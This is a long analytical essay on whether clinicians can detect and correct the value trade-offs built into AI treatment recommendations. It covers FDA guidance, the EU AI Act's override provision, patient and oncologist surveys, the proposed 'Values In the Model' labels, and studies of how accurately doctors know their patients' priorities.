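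*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), a final guidance that does not bind developers, explains how the agency interprets the conditions. The FDA issued it on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with a version containing a minor correction on January 29. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and patient population. They should also identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should give relevant information about the individual patient and flag anything missing. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

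Nearly everything on this list concerns medical evidence. A developer could supply all of it for the prostate system without mentioning that the system puts a weight of 0.9 on cancer control. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails the fourth condition. It fails because the clinician can't get the full study reports, and because the software does not identify the studies closest to the patient or considerations such as the drugs' warnings. The FDA does not ask whether the ranking favors relief of symptoms or freedom from side effects, although two patients with the same depression could reasonably disagree about which matters more.

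The FDA's guidance can also be read more broadly, as allowing the "basis" of a recommendation to include values, although the FDA does not ask developers to disclose them. In an example about cancer drugs, the agency expects the software to give "the basis of the prioritization", which could include the weight on each outcome. It also says that recommendations should not rest on inputs that omit material information, and a patient's priorities are arguably material to a choice of treatment. Another example, a program that drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment, includes patient preferences as an input.

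The 2026 revision makes this gap more important. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, compares the revision with the 2022 version and lists more explicit permission for single recommendations among the main changes. The FDA still reads the third condition as excluding software that issues a specific treatment directive, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

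One of the FDA's examples suggests that this can affect preference-sensitive decisions, even though these by definition have more than one medically reasonable option. It describes software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. The inputs are the patient's history, how long the symptoms have lasted, and the clinical findings, but not the patient's preferences. Weinstein and Gurel count operations for chronic back pain among the decisions that depend on the patient's goals. A surgeon can still discuss the alternatives with a referred patient before any operation, but a patient whom the software assigns to conservative management may never have that discussion.

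The FDA also gives an example that fits much better with the view that the clinician supplies the patient's values. In it, software estimates the risks of death and complications at 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The estimates support planning and shared decision-making, but the software leaves the choice to the clinician and patient.

### The power to override in European law

The European Union's AI Act classifies most medical AI as "high-risk", according to *Patients’ Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care* (2026), a survey of cancer patients. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able, among other things, to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

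These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The override provision lets the clinician reject a recommendation on any grounds, but sets no standard for what the recommendation must be based on. A doctor could therefore reject a medically sound recommendation solely because it does not fit the patient. However, she would need to know the outcomes and weights to notice the poor fit, and the right to override does not give her that information.

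Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, make a related criticism of several laws and guidelines, including the AI Act and World Health Organization guidance. These texts require that a human be able to overrule the system but leave the human to work out when that is appropriate, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could override a reliable one.

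### What clinicians and patients expect

Oncologists largely share the assumption that the doctor should be able to review the system's advice. *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey mailed to a random sample of US oncologists between November 2022 and July 2023, which 204 completed, a response rate of 52.7 percent. Of these, 84.8 percent said that oncologists must be able to explain an AI model for treatment decisions before anyone uses it in the clinic, while only 23.0 percent said that patients must be able to explain it too.

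The survey also asked respondents what they would do if an FDA-approved model chose a different regimen from the one they had planned to recommend. The most common answer, from 36.8 percent, was to present both options and let the patient decide. Hantel and colleagues found this paradoxical, since most respondents did not expect patients to understand the models, yet many would ask patients to choose between a model's recommendation and their own. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Hantel told an interviewer that many physicians seem unsure how to act in such situations.

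Presenting both options can still be good practice. A patient can choose between two regimens without understanding the model if the oncologist can explain what each would probably mean for survival and daily life. But if she can say only that she prefers one and the model recommends the other, the patient has to choose based on whether he trusts her or the model, rather than on what he values. The survey did not establish which of these conversations the oncologists had in mind.

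In the survey, 76.5 percent of respondents agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9 percent were confident that they could tell how representative a model's data were. The confidence question was about evidence, and the survey had no equivalent question about spotting the values in a recommendation.

Patients also want a doctor in charge. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a West Health-Gallup Center survey of 5,330 US adults, released in November 2026. Fifty-six percent would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, but only 9 percent would want AI making medical decisions without a doctor's review.

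The answers on specific tasks bear directly on Di Nucci's distinction:

| Share of patients comfortable | Medical images | Medication |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides, doctor can override | 53% | 49% |
| Doctor decides, with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| No doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

Patients were about equally comfortable with AI making the decision (first row) and AI giving advice (second row). They cared more that a doctor was involved. If patients assume that a doctor's power to override the AI protects them, they may not think to ask whether the doctor has checked the recommendation against their priorities.

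In the clinician survey, 36 percent of doctors thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions a doctor could override. News reports described a gap of 20 percentage points between this and the 56 percent figure for patients. The two figures measure different things, because the 36 percent is the share of doctors who believed this about most of their patients, not a share of patients.

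Answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable. That looks much less favorable than Gallup's result. But when Pew offered the option of a final human review, 47 percent were open to AI making a diagnosis with that review, and another 3 percent were open to AI doing it alone. Both surveys suggest that many people accept AI provided a human checks it. Their published results do not show what people expect the human to check for.

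### When the clinician and the system disagree

Pozzi and colleagues examine what a clinician should do when the system's recommendation differs from her own. Their case is a 75-year-old who arrives at the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a lung artery. Untreated embolisms can be fatal, and the standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing. But anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding, and this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. For clots this small, the evidence is mixed and the guidelines leave room for judgment.

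A hypothetical system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. The physician, Dr. Parker, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences with anticoagulants, worries about bleeding.

Pozzi and colleagues consider three common answers. Some philosophers argue that the doctor should defer to the system, at least where its judgments are as good as an expert's or better. Deferring would be quick, but PE-TER may have no information about the patient's worries, and good average performance does not make up for that missing information. Overruling the system keeps a responsible human in control, but Dr. Parker could then miss something useful in its output. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger of overruling with a 2015 rollercoaster crash in England, in which five people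 were seriously injured after staff overrode a computerized safety system, but they acknowledge that similar medical cases are poorly documented.

The third answer is to ask another physician whenever the doctor and the system disagree. The second physician can exchange reasons with Dr. Parker, but a patient with an embolism may not have time for this, and the second physician might suggest a third treatment. Another doctor's opinion also does not reveal what the patient wants, which the preference check requires.

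Pozzi and colleagues instead ask where the disagreement comes from. Neither Dr. Parker nor PE-TER has necessarily made a mistake. Their recommendations may rest on different evidence, or on the same evidence with the risks weighed differently. Both recommendations could even be cautious, with PE-TER's meant to prevent another clot and Dr. Parker's to prevent a bleed.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that the full dose lowers the chance of a dangerous clot from 4 percent to 1 percent, and raises the chance of a major bleed from 2 percent to 7 percent. Count the harm of a clot as 1 and the harm of a bleed as b. The expected harm per 100 patients is then:

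- Full dose: 1 + 7b
- Monitoring: 4 + 2b

The full dose is better than monitoring only if b, the weight of a bleed relative to a clot, is below 0.6. If PE-TER uses b = 0.4, it will recommend the full dose, which has an expected harm of 3.8, against 4.8 for monitoring. For a patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot, b is 1 and monitoring is better, with an expected harm of 6 against 8 for the full dose.

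As in the prostate example, an error in the forecasts could lead to the same recommendation. If PE-TER missed the history of bleeding and put the risk of a bleed on the drug at 4 percent, it would recommend the full dose even with the patient's own weight of 1, by 5 to 6. Dr. Parker can tell the two situations apart by comparing the system's percentages with her own, but only if PE-TER shows its forecasts for both options. If the percentages differ, she should look at the evidence first. If they match, the dispute is about weights, and she should ask the patient.

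The patient's fear needs the same care, because it may reflect a value or a belief. Someone who nearly died of a bleed may consider another bleed worse than a clot, which is a reason to change b. But the fear may also come from overestimating the risk, and then accurate figures might ease it. Pozzi and colleagues treat the fear mainly as another reason for Dr. Parker's caution. They don't work out what would follow if the patient's priorities conflicted with the doctor's plan.

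They suggest that Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of anticoagulant, which takes PE-TER's output into account without following it entirely. This could be the best treatment, but a compromise between a doctor and a system is not necessarily good for the patient. A patient who would accept almost any risk of a clot to avoid another bleed should still prefer monitoring.

### When they agree

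When the clinician and the AI agree, the clinician loses the reason to stop and think that disagreement would at least provide. Pozzi and colleagues warn against treating agreement as unproblematic. They cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", where doctor and system are both wrong and their agreement makes the doctor more confident.

The same thing can happen with values. If Dr. Parker had also counted a bleed as 0.4 of a clot, she and PE-TER would both have recommended the full dose, which is the worse option for a patient who counts a bleed as equal to a clot. A rule that calls for a second opinion only after a disagreement would not have applied.

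This kind of agreement is especially likely when a system has learned from doctors. Grote and Berens argue that deferring to an algorithm can be reasonable because it has probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians. That is a reason to trust it on medical facts, but the system may also have learned the value trade-offs its users already make, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that a treatment suits the patient.

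Doctors and the program may also agree in most cases. In the Indian study of Watson, they agreed in 96.4 percent of lung cancer cases, though the scoring was generous. Doctors who asked about a patient's priorities only when they disagreed with the program would have asked in about one case in 28. If clinicians are to supply the patient's values, they have to ask about them even when the program recommends what they expected.

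## The view that systems should be tested and labelled for their values

A clinician who agrees with a system has little reason to suspect that it favours one kind of treatment, and may never notice this from seeing its recommendations one at a time. Some researchers therefore want others to test each system before clinicians rely on it, and to publish the trade-offs it tends to make.

### Why one recommendation reveals so little

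If the system recommends surgery in the prostate example, a clinician who knows all four outcome scores can conclude only that the system's weight on cancer control is above 0.83. A tester can learn more because she can choose the cases, while a clinician can't choose her patients. The tester could add a case in which surgery gains 0.02 of cancer control and loses 0.38 of function, so that the recommendation switches at a weight of 0.95. If the system recommends monitoring in that case, its weight is between 0.83 and 0.95, and more cases can narrow the range.

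Some leanings are too small for any one clinician to notice but still matter across a health system. Isaac Kohane has said that a 3 percent decrease in the rate at which insurers approve care could redirect billions of dollars, Harvard Magazine reports. If approvals fell from 90 to 87 in every 100 requests, reliably detecting the drop would take about 1,800 requests from before the change and 1,800 from after it, according to a standard sample-size calculation.

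Patients have some protection against the leanings of human doctors. Kohane notes in the abstract for *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, a panel at the medical informatics association AMIA, that patients can reasonably assume their doctor shares some of their goals, whereas an AI model's values may be those of patients, providers or third parties. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) add in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that patients can choose another doctor or get a second opinion. A surgeon who favors operating affects only her own patients, but a widely used model's leaning affects patients wherever it is used. Kohane argues in the NEJM AI podcast *What Values are in AI?* (2025) that some models are already conservative and others aggressive, and that no regulatory framework examines how those preferences form.

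### The "Values In the Model" label

The main proposal came out of Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE), a conference series that Harvard Medical School (HMS) co-hosts. The first meeting, in October 2023, produced broad principles for medical AI (Medical Xpress, 2024). The second, in Portland, Maine, in September 2025, worked on a framework for testing the values of AI systems. Rebecca Brendel of the HMS Center for Bioethics said that physicians, patients and health systems are "operating in the dark" about those values, according to the center.

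*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), by Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, proposes a "Values In the Model" (VIM) label for each clinical AI tool. The label would show whether the tool tends toward aggressive or conservative treatment, whether it puts a patient's autonomy ahead of preventing harm, and how far it tries to save resources. Kohane led the paper, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*.

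Developers would disclose whether they built the system to advise from a particular viewpoint, such as that of a hospital that charges for each service, and whether they deliberately trained it to recommend more interventions. The rest of the information would come from testing the system on a large library of vignettes, short clinical cases in which values conflict. For example, a patient might want a treatment that is unlikely to work, or a patient's wishes might conflict with public health.

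Clinicians, patients, insurers, hospital leaders, public health experts, ethicists and policymakers would help develop and validate these vignettes. The vignettes have no answer key, so the spread of each group's answers would serve as a reference point. A label might show that a system's choices usually match those of most insurers and differ from those of most patients. Goldberg and colleagues doubt that training on more hospital records would solve the problem, because those records also reflect financial incentives, time pressure and an incomplete understanding of what patients wanted.

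### Back pain and the feeding tube

The label would cover allocative decisions, which concern how an organization spends or earns money, and individual-care decisions, which concern the trade-offs for one patient. Goldberg and colleagues illustrate allocative decisions with a 60-year-old man who has lower back pain and could receive either of two medically defensible recommendations. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends an MRI scan, which could rule out rare but serious conditions and also brings in income. A system tuned by an insurer recommends watchful waiting and suggests that physical therapy could speed his recovery.

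Disclosure is most useful in a case like this, because the patient has no reason to share either organization's financial goal, and a clinician who knows about the goal can ask what the system left out. But disclosure doesn't settle what to do, since waiting may be right for this man even if the insurer favors it to save money.

Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI’s Defining Issue* reports that Elevance Health, a large American insurer, already automates parts of prior authorization, in which an insurer approves care in advance. Humans still review denials, which protects patients from a wrongful refusal but not from a system that approves too much care.

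The second example is a young woman in the hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses oral supplements, her food intake has not increased in 24 hours, and her weight has been stable since admission. The question is whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47 percent emphasized the duty to protect her autonomy and 53 percent the duty to prevent imminent harm. The answers of 14 language models also varied, from forced intervention to watchful waiting or deferring to her wishes, and some included concerns about legal liability.

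Clinicians were so evenly divided that a label showing only whether a model agreed with the majority would be misleading. A model that deferred to the patient would be labelled as diverging from clinicians, even though almost half of them agreed with her. The label would need to show how many clinicians were on each side.

This case also differs from an ordinary preference check such as the prostate example, where everyone accepts that the man's own priorities should decide. Here people disagree about whether the patient's refusal should decide at all, given how ill she is. A model's answer is therefore useful for judging how readily it would override a patient, but it does not show how the model weighs survival against side effects for a patient who is free to choose.

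### Using a label at the bedside

Suppose a label describes a system as leaning toward intervention. An invented clinic has 200 patients, and surgery fits the values of 100 of them while monitoring fits the other 100. The system recommends surgery to 90 of the patients it fits and to 60 of those it doesn't:

| System's recommendation | Patients | Treatment fits | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
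| Surgery | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Monitoring | 50 | 40 | 80% |

A clinician who knows about the leaning has good reason to question recommendations for surgery more closely. But the label doesn't show which 60 of the 150 patients should have had monitoring. She still has to ask patients what matters to them, and if she asks every patient, the label adds little. It could do harm if it leads her to discount a recommendation for surgery for a man who would accept almost any side effect to control his cancer.

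Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that an individual's preferences may differ from those of the majority in any group. They present the label as a way to help people choose, oversee and interpret systems, with decisions still resting on clinical judgment and patient preference where necessary.

A label that gave an actual weight would be more useful. If a system gives cancer control a weight of 0.9 and recommends surgery, surgery also suits any man who gives cancer control a higher weight, as long as the system's outcome estimates are sound. The clinician can infer this without seeing the estimates, but she can't tell whether surgery suits a man who gives cancer control a weight of 0.6.

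A second system with a known weight of 0.5 would help with this patient. If both systems use the same sound estimates and both recommend surgery, surgery suits every man whose weight is between 0.5 and 0.9. If they disagree, the recommendation changes at some weight between theirs, and the clinician knows she has to find out the patient's own priorities. This would partly address the problem of a doctor and a system agreeing because they share priorities.

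Chandak and colleagues discuss a related idea, a "jury" of models with different priorities, but leave open whether combining the models would improve recommendations. Choosing the models would require a value judgment, and running several costs more and takes longer than running one.

Both uses depend on the test measuring values rather than beliefs about medicine. A system that overestimated how well surgery works would also be labelled as leaning toward intervention. To separate the two, the vignettes would have to state the likely outcomes of each option, so that the system judged only the trade-off.

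### One label for several specialties

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) had models rate how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5, when the patient had stated no preferences. GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation 4.0 on a cardiology case and 3.0 on an oncology case. Basu concludes that models need a separate label for each specialty, since an average of 3.5 would describe neither recommendation. This is sensible, but with only one case per specialty, the gap may reflect differences between the patients rather than the specialties.

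Even within a specialty, a summary of a model's values can change depending on which physicians help produce it. Chandak and colleagues estimate how much priority models give to four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They rely on physicians to judge which principles each treatment option promotes or violates. When other physicians made those judgments, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only 2 of 12 models. The findings about which models came closest to the physicians' own priorities were more stable. A label would therefore be safer if it compared a model's priorities with those of a group of physicians than if it listed autonomy as the model's top priority.

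Chandak and colleagues also treat their results as specific to the version of the model they tested, so a label could go out of date with the next update. Instructions from a hospital or software company can also change a model's recommendations. The label in the VIM proposal could partly address this by showing whether a system becomes prone to cutting costs when its prompt places it under capitation, where a provider is paid a fixed sum per patient and keeps what it doesn't spend. The label would then have to describe the product a hospital uses rather than the underlying model.

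### Who would keep the labels current

According to Basu, Goldberg and colleagues concluded that no existing organization combines the expertise in AI, medicine and ethics needed to maintain such labels. The work would be continuous, because widely used test cases are likely to end up in developers' training data. A good result may then show only that the model has seen the case before, so the proposers want to refresh the library of test cases periodically.

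They also point to MEDLOG, a proposed system for logging what AI tools do, along with the full clinical context. Logs could show that a tool behaves differently with real patients than it did on vignettes. But unless someone also recorded what each patient valued, a log could show that a tool often recommended surgery, but not whether it did so too often.

Testers also need a source for the reference answers. Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, calls for an international effort to collect clinical decisions from laypeople and professionals, including both what they do and what they think they should do. For the part of a label that covers allocation, testers could build on work such as *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models' choices about scarce kidneys with people's.

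Kohane wants to test models in settings as different as rural India and Chinese and American cities, Harvard Magazine reports. When asked whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, he said that developers can and should adjust models to local differences. That could make a model's default recommendations fit a community's values better, though two patients in that community with the same cancer may still want opposite things.

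Kohane's own pilot suggests that such adjustment has unpredictable effects. He took 200 pairs of simulated patients, decided which patient in each pair should get priority, and compared his choices with those of three models available in 2024. The models' choices matched his less often in ambiguous cases. Giving the models examples of decisions moved GPT-4 closer to his choices but Claude further away. Testers would have to measure a model again after any such adjustment.

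Independence could also be a problem. The sponsors of the 2025 RAISE conference included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and such companies have a commercial interest in how labels describe their products. This doesn't discredit the proposal, but it is a reason not to let developers run the tests themselves.

### Whether clinicians would read them

The nearest American precedent is the "model card" for predictive AI in electronic health records. Under a rule finalized in late 2023, developers of certified record systems must disclose 31 "source attributes" for each such tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* explains that the intended readers included the software's users. A letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the cards to nutrition labels and lists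 contents such as the tool's purpose, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation. None of these items would show how a tool weighs survival against function.

ONC, the federal health IT office that created the model card requirements, proposes to "fully remove" them in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The change was still a proposal in August 2026. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. A lack of demonstrated benefit is weak evidence that the cards are useless, especially when the requirement is so recent, but advocates of a values label would face the same demand for proof.

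Such documents may be more useful to hospitals than to individual doctors. *ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook on AI governance, describes how several major academic medical centers adopted the model card format for their own AI documentation. The handbook also includes the 31 attributes in its checklist for adopting a new tool. A committee can compare labels before a hospital buys a tool, whereas a doctor would have to find time to read them between patients. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, an interview study, one participant said that some doctors refuse to use anything they must look up in another system, while others accept the extra effort if it helps.

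In another interview study, *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications*, experts said that physicians need good studies to judge whether an AI tool is worth adopting. One interviewee wanted research that large companies had not commissioned. These are accounts of what people want or expect, not observations of whether a label changes doctors' decisions. They also concern evidence about performance, and doctors might use a statement of a system's values differently.

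## Whether clinicians know what their patients value, and how firm those values are

Even a well-maintained label would show the clinician only the system's weights. She also needs to know the patient's weights, at least roughly, to compare the two.

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' Preferences Matter*, a report for the British health charity the King's Fund, argue that most doctors think they judge their patients' preferences well, and that these doctors are "dangerously wrong". Their example is Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure who has a mastectomy for breast cancer because her surgeon insists on it. Later she learns that a friend of the same age chose hormone therapy to slow the cancer, expecting to die of something else first. Susan regrets the operation but never mentions it, so the surgeon has no reason to think anything went wrong. Mulley and colleagues call this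 a silent misdiagnosis. Susan's case is only an illustration, and Mulley received royalties from a distributor of decision aids, but it is plausible that doctors fail to learn from such mistakes because they never hear about them.

Some clinicians believe they are following patients' preferences even though they don't regularly ask about them. In *Patient preferences in geriatric wards*, Ihle-Hansen, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 289 staff on 12 Norwegian wards, just under a quarter of them doctors. Forty-three percent said they clarified patients' treatment preferences only sometimes or never. Of those 125 people, 23 still reported that treatment followed the patients' preferences.

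### Ten urologists and ten architects

Tentori, Pighin and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the gap*, tested whether urologists knew how much weight the men they had just advised gave to different considerations. The 20 patients had been diagnosed with localized prostate cancer within the previous four weeks and had not started treatment. Each had discussed his options with one of 10 urologists in northeast Italy, who had recommended a treatment.

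Tentori and colleagues described the treatments by eight attributes: curing the cancer, relieving disorders the cancer causes, duration, discomfort, temporary urinary problems, temporary digestive problems, permanent erectile dysfunction, and other permanent problems. Each patient rated the importance of every attribute from 0 to 100, and his urologist estimated those ratings. Elstein and colleagues had earlier asked doctors instead which weights would be in their patients' best interest, so doctors who knew what their patients valued could still have given different weights because they disagreed.

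Ten architects, matched to the urologists for age and gender, made the same estimates. They never met the patients and knew only each man's age and diagnosis.

The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, such as cure and discomfort, and two rankings put each pair either in the same order or in opposite orders. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by 28. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and random guessing averages 0. The table converts tau into pairs, ignoring ties:

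| Rankings compared | Tau | Pairs in the same order (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and architect | 0.29 | 18 |
| Patient and urologist | 0.33 | 19 |
| Patient's own rankings by two methods | 0.55 | 22 |
| Proposed minimum for judging on a patient's behalf | 0.80 | 25 |

The urologists, who had met and advised these men, got about one more pair right than the architects.

Even a tau of 0.33 does not require much knowledge of the patient. Most participants considered cure the most important attribute. Someone who ranked cure first for such a patient and ordered the other seven attributes at random would get all 7 pairs that include cure right and, on average, half of the other 21. That is 17.5 of 28 pairs, or a tau of 0.25. Most of the urologists' agreement with their patients could therefore come from knowing that men with cancer want to be cured.

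The results for single attributes support this reading. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was within one rank of the patient's own ranking. The urologists were right 74 percent of the time for cure but 22 percent for permanent erectile dysfunction, compared with 41 percent for the architects and about 34 percent for random ranking. Differences this size could be due to chance in such a small sample. But erectile dysfunction is one of the main risks of surgery, and the urologists showed no sign of knowing how much their patients cared about it.

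Ten urologists are too few to establish that urologists in general do no better than architects. The urologists' individual averages ranged from 0.06 to 0.61. The team calculated that the data were about three times as likely if the two groups were equally accurate as if they differed, which is weak evidence. A larger study might well find that urologists have some advantage. The finding that urologists fell short of 0.8 is more secure, since it was statistically clear even in this sample. The researchers also excluded patients whom the urologist was unsure of remembering, which should have helped the urologists.

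The team did not calculate how often a urologist's error put a patient on the wrong side of the crossover weight and so would have changed which treatment seemed to fit him.

### Knowing patients in general

Clinicians can do much better when judging the average patient. Wessels, de Graeff and colleagues (2010), in *Are health care professionals able to judge cancer patients' health care preferences*, asked 386 Dutch cancer patients how important various aspects of care were to them. Sixty professionals filled in the same questionnaire as they thought patients would. The aspects ranked in almost the same order in both sets of average scores (Spearman correlation 0.92). Spearman's measure usually gives higher values than Kendall's, so the contrast with 0.33 is somewhat smaller than it looks. The largest gap was for modern hospital equipment, which patients scored at 84 out of 100 and professionals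 expected them to score at 66.

This is reassuring about how hospitals plan their services, but it is little evidence about the preference check. The questionnaire covered matters such as staff expertise, waiting times, food and privacy, but not the trade-off between survival and side effects. Some of the ranking was also easy to guess, since nearly everyone cares more about avoiding medical mistakes than about meeting fellow patients. Only 13 percent of the professionals were physicians. Most importantly, the professionals were estimating what patients want on average, and a doctor can know that exactly and still be wrong about an individual patient.

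Doctors sometimes misjudge even what patients want from treatment on average. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a BMJ article based on the King's Fund report, cites research on breast cancer in which doctors believed that 71 percent of patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7 percent did. Doctors also believed that 96 percent of patients considering chemotherapy rated living as long as possible as a top priority, but only 59 percent did. A doctor who believed this would see nothing odd in an AI system that ranks treatments by survival alone, although about four in ten of these patients did not rate survival as a top priority.

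A survey in Taiwan, *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, found an even wider gap. Nearly 90 percent of patients favored supportive care, which aims at comfort, but only 15.8 percent of physicians believed their patients preferred it. Almost half thought their patients had no preference, and about a third thought their patients favored life-prolonging treatment.

Doctors can also misjudge a preference that they could learn by asking one question. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* compared whether patients wanted to know their risk of dying within a year with what their physicians thought they wanted. The physicians were right in 285 of 518 cases, or 55 percent. Given how often each answer came up, chance alone would have produced about 52 percent. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that is 0 at chance level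 and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.066.

### Whether doctors' advice follows patients' preferences

A doctor who misjudges how much weight a patient gives to different considerations might still give advice that fits the patient's preferences, for instance because the patient objects to anything else. Some researchers have therefore compared doctors' recommendations directly with what patients prefer.

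Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, did this for metastatic pancreatic cancer, which has spread to other organs and usually kills within months. The main options were FOLFIRINOX, an intensive combination of chemotherapy drugs; NABGEM, a combination that is generally easier to tolerate; and best supportive care, which relieves symptoms without attacking the cancer. At 10 Dutch centers, the oncologist explained the options and recorded a preferred treatment after the first consultation. Most patients then had a few days to think, with an online decision aid to use at home. Of the patients choosing a first treatment, 59 stated a preference in the aid:

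| Treatment the patient preferred | Patients | Oncologist preferred something else |
|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX | 27 | 2 (7%) |
| NABGEM | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| Best supportive care | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Total | 59 | 22 (37%) |

The more a patient wanted to limit treatment, the less often the oncologist's advice and the eventual treatment matched the patient's preference. Ninety-one percent of the patients who preferred FOLFIRINOX received it, compared with 57 percent of those who preferred NABGEM and 44 percent of those who preferred supportive care. Before the study, only 3 percent of the clinicians surveyed had expected patients to choose differently from them more often.

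The 90 percent figure comes from only 10 patients, and people with a clear medical reason for supportive care alone were unlikely to receive the aid. It also doesn't measure how often oncologists misjudge patients who want supportive care, because nobody asked the oncologists what they thought the patient wanted. Some may have given their advice on the assumption that the patient wanted active treatment. They gave it days before the patient answered, and patients may have changed their minds in between. Part of the agreement over chemotherapy could also reflect fitness for treatment, since FOLFIRINOX was not an option for about 30 percent of the patients in the wider study.

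Still, the oncologists' preferences did not seem to come from the patients. Graus and colleagues examined only medical and demographic factors, and of these, only a life expectancy of three months or less was significantly associated with preferring supportive care.

Scherr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prostate cancer in 2017. According to a summary in *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, the doctor's recommendation influenced the choice of treatment more than the patient's preference did. The recommendation depended mainly on the patient's age and how the tumor looked under the microscope, rather than on his attitudes to the treatments.

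*Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making* describes a study of more than 85,000 men with early prostate cancer in which treatment was strongly associated with the type of specialist they saw. Urologists often recommend surgery, and radiation oncologists tend to prefer radiation. Specialists may still be following their patients' preferences, because a man who wants surgery may seek out a surgeon. The same article cites evidence that men who preferred active surveillance were more likely to have a doctor who recommended it. The doctors may have listened to their patients, or the patients may have adopted their doctors' advice.

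The evidence does not show that doctors err in a consistent direction, which they could learn to correct for. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, reviewed 37 studies comparing doctors' own preferences with those of patients. In many of them, patients would accept more side effects, or a smaller benefit, than doctors would. In two others, though, patients were less willing than doctors to choose the more intensive treatment. Patients in a study of endometrial cancer wanted a 10-point gain in five-year survival before they would add chemotherapy to radiotherapy, while doctors wanted only 5. In a study of low rectal cancer, patients would accept a 20 percent risk of the tumor growing back to avoid major surgery, while doctors would accept a 5 percent risk.

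Zhang and colleagues considered the studies too varied to combine into one figure. Their review also concerns what doctors would choose, which can differ from what they think the patient would choose. Researchers have more comparable data on relatives, whom they commonly ask to predict a patient's answers to hypothetical treatment questions. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. For scenarios involving dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71 percent across study results, half of which fell between 64 and 75 percent. People who have known the patient for decades are therefore also wrong fairly often, which suggests that rushed appointments aren't the only difficulty.

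### Whether there is a fixed answer to know

All these comparisons use the patient's stated preference as the correct answer, although the preferences stated by patients in the urology study were not fully consistent.

Tentori and colleagues measured each man's weights by two methods. In direct rating, he scored each attribute separately from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the scores to add up to 100. In value hierarchy, he divided 100 points among four groups of attributes, then divided another 100 points between the two attributes in each group. Each attribute's weight was its group's points multiplied by its own points, divided by 100. The mean weight on curing the cancer was 21 by direct rating and 40 by value hierarchy.

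The same man could produce both numbers without changing his mind. Suppose he rates cure at 100 and each of the other seven attributes at 54, because he would rather avoid all of those problems. Cure then gets 100 of 478 points, or 21 percent. When he has to divide a fixed number of points instead, he gives 50 of 100 points to effectiveness and then 80 of the next 100 to cure, so cure's weight is 50 × 80 / 100 = 40 percent. The weights differ because direct rating lets him call everything important, while a fixed total makes him take points from one attribute to give them to another.

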